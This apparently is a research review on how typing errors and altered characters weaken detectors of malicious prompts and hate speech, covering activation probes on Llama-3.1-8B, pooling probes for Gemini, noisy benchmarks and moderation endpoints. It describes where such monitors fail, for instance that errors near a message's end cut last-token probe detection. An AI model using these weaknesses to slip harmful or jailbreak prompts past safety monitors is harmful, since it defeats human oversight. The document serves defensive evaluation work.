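David and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token's state in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. About a third of the messages were malicious. The malicious ones included attempts to hijack a model's instructions or get around its safety training, requests for harmful help, and scams. The researchers added errors to each test message, changing 3.3 characters on average, mostly near the end.

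| | Clean messages | With about three errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detection rate at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.993 |

Out of 1,000 malicious messages, the probe missed 26 without the typing errors and 146 with them. The AUC, which measures how well the scores rank malicious messages above harmless ones, barely changed because it covers all thresholds. The detection rate at 1% depends on how malicious messages compare with the highest-scoring harmless ones. If 12% of the malicious messages each fell below another 4.5% of the harmless ones, the AUC would fall by only 0.12 × 0.045, or about 0.005, which is roughly the drop in the table. But all of those malicious messages could then score below the threshold and be missed.

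The 85.4% slightly overstates the performance of a monitor already in use, because David and colleagues reset the threshold for the noisy messages to keep false positives at 1%. The errors lowered the average score of malicious messages and raised that of harmless ones, so an operator who kept the old threshold would probably also see more false alarms.

### Reading one position or many

A probe can also combine the states at many tokens, which is called pooling. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare several ways to do this. The work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If a probe gives token j of a message the score sⱼ, the main options are

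mean: (1/n)·Σ sⱼ

attention: Σ αⱼsⱼ

MultiMax: max sⱼ.

In the second, the weights αⱼ add up to 1 and depend on the tokens' states, so the probe can learn during training which tokens to emphasise. The attention and MultiMax probes each use several such sets of weights and add the results. Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax for long inputs, where a short harmful passage would hardly affect an average.

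David and colleagues tested five probes with the same bundle of errors and with a keyboard error in every second word. The table gives the loss in detection rate at 1% false positives, in percentage points:

| Probe | Errors mostly near the end | Error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
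| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Pooling almost eliminated the loss from errors near the end, because most of the tokens were unaffected. A small neural network that used only the last token lost 12.5 points, no better than the linear probe, so the problem was where the probe read the state rather than the probe's simplicity.

Errors throughout the message were harder to handle. They shift the state at a large share of the tokens, and a plain average includes all of them. An attention probe can give the disturbed tokens less weight, and a MultiMax probe can use a high-scoring token that the errors left intact. The difference between those two probes is too small to be meaningful, since their results varied by more than a point between test runs.

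The last-token probe's performance fell less when half the words contained errors than with the bundle, which had only about three errors. The bundle often changed the last word and the final punctuation, right next to the token the probe used, while most errors in the noisier text were far enough away for their effects to fade. The number of errors, or a noise level p, would therefore poorly predict this probe's performance without information about where the errors are.

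### Training on errors and reading later

A developer who wants to keep the last-token probe can train it on messages with errors. When David and colleagues added random combinations of similar errors to the training messages, detection on the noisy test messages rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, with no loss on clean ones. But the developer has to guess which errors users will make, and Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments showed that training on one kind of error may help little with another.

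The other remedy relies on the disturbance fading over later tokens. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and reads the model's state at the end of that text. It then discards the text before the model answers, and the user never sees it. A probe retrained to read at this later position caught 99.3% of malicious messages without added errors and 98.7% with them. This drop of 0.6 percentage points was about a sixth of the drop that remained after training on errors. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds when the model handled one message at a time, and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

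These figures are for errors near the end of the message, where reading from a later position should help most. If errors were spread throughout a long message, the later position would still reflect many disturbed tokens.

A developer could also send doubtful cases to a prompted classifier. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a probe classified the clear cases and passed fewer than 10% of messages to a language model, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. This might work well for misspelled messages, though nobody has tested it on typing errors. In the experiment with the last-token probe, the worst-affected 5% of malicious messages lost at least 0.49 on a score from 0 to 1, so a message that would have scored 0.95 could fall near the middle, and the probe would then pass it to the language model.

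### Unfamiliar datasets

All these detection rates come from test messages drawn from the same 29 datasets as the training messages. When David and colleagues instead trained the probes on 28 datasets and tested them on the remaining one, the average AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe, even before they added any errors. On the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless messages, the last-token probe caught an average of 38.9% of the malicious ones at a 1% false positive rate. With a fixed threshold, all five probes flagged at least 97% of the harmless messages in one dataset of conversations about using software tools.

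Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) had found a similar drop with 18 datasets and explained part of the cause. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well by learning what each dataset looks like. For example, it may learn that anything formatted like an office email is harmless. A classifier trained to identify a message's dataset from the language model's internal state was right 96.6% of the time. Standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training data did not close the gap.

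Typing errors reduced detection on unfamiliar datasets by only 3.5 points on average, mainly because detection was already low. On the two datasets where the last-token probe still caught more than 80% of malicious messages, errors reduced detection by 8 and 11 points. Reading 30 tokens later raised detection of clean messages from 38.9% to 47.2% but did not make it more robust to errors, which reduced it by 4.5 points. The near-complete recovery therefore applies only to familiar kinds of message.

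A probe for hate speech could behave differently from these probes for malicious prompts. The evidence in a hateful comment may be a single word, and an error in that word disturbs the state where the evidence is. Pooling would then help less, because the intact tokens may contain nothing hateful. Short comments also leave fewer tokens over which a disturbance can fade. In "What is the capital of Crance?", for example, one wrong letter in the last word turned the last token's state by 44 degrees.

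How model size affects these probes is also an open question. David and colleagues tested probes only on Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards, and only in its final layer. Larger models kept more of their accuracy in the experiment by Tsuji and colleagues, but a model that handles misspelled text better doesn't necessarily have a more stable internal state at the token the probe reads.

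## 2026: Whether newer models are more robust

Only a few of the robustness tests from 2026 compare successive versions of one model, and most of those use general questions rather than hateful posts.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two generations, researchers have to give both models the same texts, prompt and noise. It is safer to save the altered texts and send them to both models than to run the same noise program separately for each, because two runs can misspell different words.

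The settings must also match, including the number of examples in the prompt and how much the model reasons before it answers. Both models should be dated versions of the same tier, since comparing an old flagship with a new budget model doesn't separate the effect of generation from the effect of size.

Accuracy lost under noise needs its own figure, separate from overall accuracy. For example, on a balanced test, noise might lower an older model's accuracy from 80% to 70% and a newer one's from 90% to 80%. Both lose 10 points, but because guessing would give 50%, the older model keeps two thirds of its advantage over guessing and the newer one keeps three quarters. The two are equally robust by the first measure and the newer one is more robust by the second, so readers need both the clean and the noisy scores.

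Small tests can't settle whether newer models are more robust. If noise changes 15% of each model's answers between right and wrong, independently for the two models, then 400 texts give a margin of error of about ±5.4 points for the difference between their accuracy losses. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 2,900 texts. Sending the clean texts twice also helps, because some labels change even between identical requests.

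The July 2026 study tested older and newer models on the same task at the same noise levels, but its λ combines accuracy on clean text with the accuracy lost to noise.

### Altered exam questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, using 15 kinds of change in four groups: word-level changes, padding around the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. The word-level group is closest to noise in posts and includes typing errors, missing function words, split or merged words and extra spaces. By default, each word had a 50% chance of a typing error, which is higher than the p = 0.3 that Ryu and colleagues consider realistic.

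The table shows results for word-level changes with no examples in the prompt. The last column is calculated from the published figures and assumes that guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Share of the above-guessing score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 3.2 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 5.5 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 4.3 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 3.4 | 11% |
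| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4 | 3.4 | 10% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.6 | 1.6 | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.7 | 1.6 | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 | 2.0 | 7% |

Llama 3.3 70B is a newer release of the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, so these two models offer the closest to a fair comparison of generations. The newer model was 2.2 points more accurate on both the original and the altered questions, so the alterations lowered both models' accuracy by the same number of points.

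Scores fell less for larger Llama models, but Qwen3 models lost about the same share at every size. GPT-5's score fell much more than Claude Opus 4.5's, but GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Typing errors alone lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points and Claude's by 4.3. Comparisons between the commercial and open models are less reliable because the commercial models had to name the letter of the answer, while the researchers scored the open models by the probability they gave to each option.

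A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes every change of order, even a swap between two nearly equal models. For typing errors, the rank correlation between the old and new orders averaged 0.82. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94 and three separate swaps give 0.83, so the typical reshuffle was moderate.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's results into variation between questions, because some are harder than others, and variation within questions, because a model may answer some versions of a question correctly and others incorrectly. A question that a model answers correctly in 8 of 10 versions adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the within-question part before averaging over questions, and one that it always answers correctly adds nothing. Variation within questions made up roughly half of the total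 for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. This share covers all the kinds of change, not only typing errors, and models that are close to guessing will often switch answers.

Another pair of successive models gave a very different result. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models could sort 500 user requests by what the user wanted. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points when the requests contained typing errors. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, lost only 1.3. The researchers generated the errors only once, so the exact figures could change, but a gap of ten points is large for 500 requests. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built on a Qwen model of similar size lost 25.9 points, so further training may also make a model less robust.

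### Size and compression

A newer model may also be larger or more compressed than the one it replaces. Models are usually compressed by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each and one with 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each both take up about 15 gigabytes.

Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, studied this trade-off with four Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and versions compressed to between 2 and 8 bits per parameter. They altered trivia questions in 15 ways, nine affecting characters and six affecting words. Accuracy on both the original and the altered questions rose with a model's total bits (parameters times bits per parameter). For a given total, 4-bit models did best, so a larger compressed model generally beat a smaller uncompressed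 one.

This is good evidence that larger models are more accurate on noisy text, but it doesn't show that noise reduces their accuracy less, since they were also more accurate on the original questions. Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantisation makes models more robust. Their detailed comparison of quantised and uncompressed versions of one 8-billion-parameter model supports this for uncertainty estimates, but the two versions had similar accuracy on altered questions.

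At 4-bit precision and above, the largest models' uncertainty estimates were less reliable than smaller models' for identifying wrong answers to altered questions. If hate-speech classification behaves the same way, a platform that switches to a larger model would get fewer errors but find it harder to pick out doubtful cases for human review.

### A common set of alterations

The same model can look robust in one study and fragile in another because the studies used different programs to add noise. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) addresses this with a catalogue of 68 standard text changes in 11 families and software that applies them one at a time. Most of the changes give identical output when the text, settings and random seed are the same. Sixteen, such as paraphrases, need a language model and can vary between runs.

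To check whether the changes preserve meaning, Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The model rated the meaning as the same in every pair with formatting changes, 74% of pairs with word-level changes (which include typing errors), and 15% of pairs with changes meant to alter the content.

Romanou and colleagues had reported a much higher figure for their riskiest word-level changes, with 99.8% of the altered questions keeping the information needed to answer them. The two checks used different criteria, and comparing meaning is the stricter one, since an exam question can lose several words and still be answerable. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, may also have misread some of Tran's altered texts, since it lost accuracy on misspelled questions in Brittlebench. A moderation test needs a third criterion, whether people would still give the altered post its original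 label.

Tran's early results also show that overall accuracy can hide the effects of noise. Replacing words with others that people often confuse with them changed about fifty of each model's answers, but hardly changed any model's overall accuracy, because nearly as many answers became right as became wrong.

### Altered harmful text

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recent models on Chinese posts, many of them harmful, in which some characters had an unusual visual form. Unlike Zhao and Abdi, they checked that people could still read the altered text. Two annotators looked at 572 altered characters without context and identified the original character 99% of the time.

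The models sorted each post into one of four categories, two of them harmful. The researchers compared 176,916 pairs of original and altered inputs, keeping the model, prompt and other settings the same within each pair. Altering the words that determined the label did more damage than altering the rest of the post. Overall, the alterations raised the false negative rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7. In the July study, by contrast, GPT-5.2 flagged fewer harmless comments as the noise increased.

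Accuracy fell by 5.0 points, but the models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had originally got right. The published results for each category imply that about 50% of the original decisions were correct. Losing 24.3% of those would lower accuracy by 12.2 points, so wrong decisions that became right must have added back about 7.2 points. The low starting accuracy partly reflects difficult labels, since the annotators also agreed only weakly before discussing their differences.

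The 12 models include two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the pairs don't isolate the effect of a new generation. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, for example, differ in tier as well as version, as do Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The older text-moderation model and its successor, omni-moderation, had the same F1 of 0.838 on unaltered texts written by language models when each used its best cutoff. On deliberately altered hateful texts, the newer model's miss rate was typically about five percentage points lower, but it still missed most of them.

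Even this small improvement is uncertain. The older model had already passed 6 of the 120 test texts, or 5%, before anyone altered them, which could account for much of the difference. The alterations also depended on how each endpoint responded, so the two models didn't receive the same noisy texts.

The newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 lines.

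### The same sentence about different groups

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four current models from Chinese providers in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%. Because 421 of HateCheck's templates, 325 of them hateful, are identical for all seven groups, they could test whether changing only the group changes the label.

For each group g, they calculated the excess error

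Δ(g) = average over templates of [e(g) − mean of e(h) over the other six groups],

where e is 1 if the model mislabels the sentence and 0 if it labels it correctly. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template contributes 1 to the figure for women. If it misses the sentence for every group, the template contributes 0, because the sentence is equally hard in all versions. These are the results for hateful sentences about women, with 95% confidence intervals:

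| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

MiniMax had the lowest overall accuracy but the smallest gap. Hy4 missed roughly 10% of the hateful sentences about women but only 1% to 2% of the same sentences about other groups. Earlier tests found similar gaps in BERT classifiers and GPT-3.5, so this weakness has appeared in several generations of models.

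The models also gave a short reason for each label. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence when it was about women but caught it when it was about other groups. In 22 of these, it described the hostility towards women as personal or not aimed at a group, but described the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group. This pattern is consistent, though a model's stated reason isn't necessarily what caused its decision.

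Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt made little difference to the gaps for women, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap went from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and either change could be due to chance. But Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4 cited this omission when it passed sentences it had previously flagged.

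Some apparent errors are disagreements about definitions. All four models mislabelled the same 26 texts, whereas about three would be expected if their errors were independent. Twenty-four of them abuse an individual or a target that isn't a protected group. The models labelled these texts hateful, but HateCheck doesn't count such abuse as hate, so better handling of noise wouldn't change the labels.

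### Misses that noise did not cause

Wang and Song also examined pairs of sentences with the same correct label, which they describe as plain sentences and their respelled variants. They measured whether errors occurred together using the correlation

φ = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / √(P₁(1 − P₁)P₂(1 − P₂)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the error rates on the plain and altered sentences and P₁₂ is the share of pairs in which the model gets both wrong. If errors on the altered sentences had nothing to do with errors on the plain ones, φ would be about zero. For Hy4 it was 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.72. Many of the errors involved women, and Hy4 missed both the plain sentence and its variant.

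Hy4 got both sentences right in 0.7 percentage points more of the 1,446 pairs than independent errors would predict. If its error rates on plain and altered sentences were equal, the published figures imply roughly 19 errors on each, with about 10 pairs wrong both times. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. So about half of the errors on altered sentences also occurred on the plain versions, and correcting the spelling would not have removed them.

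Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and MiniMax's correlation of 0.33 had an interval from 0 to 0.62. HateCheck's spelling tests contain only 760 texts, so some of the 1,446 pairs probably differ in ways other than spelling.

Still, any test of noise is more useful if it separates the errors noise introduces from those the model already made. In the July 2026 study, GPT-5.2 missed 22 of 200 hateful comments with no added noise and 158 when every word was altered, so at least 136 of the 158 misses were new. At low noise levels, existing errors would make up a larger share of the misses, and a platform could waste effort on correcting spelling when the problem is that the model misclassifies hate speech regardless of spelling.

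### Capability, provider and settings

The main evidence that robustness rises with capability is accuracy on noisy text. Balanced accuracy on HateCheck rose from about 69% for Perspective in 2020 to 85% for GPT-3.5 in 2023 and above 95% for Wang and Song's models. Detection of misspelled hate improved similarly. Hy4 missed nine sentences about women in the spelling tests, which contain about 109 sentences per group if the groups are equally represented. It therefore caught roughly 92% of the misspelled hate against women, the group it handled worst. The two BERT classifiers of 2020 caught 57% and 47% across all groups.

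It is also plausible that newer models are more robust, because a more capable model can use more of the surrounding text to work out a damaged word. In the experiment by Tsuji and colleagues, larger Gemma models kept more of their accuracy when a definition contained a typing error. But the HateCheck trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because newer models may have seen the HateCheck sentences during training.

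The opposing case is that loss under noise depends more on the provider, the settings and the task than on general capability. In a further set of results from Romanou and colleagues, apparently based on answers that the open models wrote out in full, typing errors lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 7.5 points without examples in the prompt and 18.3 points with them. For Qwen3 8B, examples made almost no difference. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering made it more accurate, but its average loss under three damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

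Prompts had similarly uneven effects on harmful text. When Wang and colleagues warned the models that characters might be altered, the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after alteration rose by only 1.0 to 1.4 points on text input, averaged over all 12 models. For the two Intern models, it rose by 8 to 11 points when the whole post was altered. Including the warning in the prompt could therefore change how those two models compare with others.

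The two cases partly concern different quantities, accuracy on noisy text and the loss caused by noise. Capability seems to predict accuracy on noisy text well, largely because more capable models start from a higher level. It predicts the loss much less well. The loss did not change from Llama 3.1 to 3.3, but it shrank considerably from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. A platform that only wants to miss fewer hateful posts can often benefit from a newer model even if the model's loss is no smaller.

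A more decisive test would run three or four dated versions of the same tier from one provider on identical noisy posts, using several prompts for each version. A loss that shrank steadily from version to version under every prompt would support the capability case. If the loss varied more between prompts than between versions, a robustness score for a model alone would be of little use.
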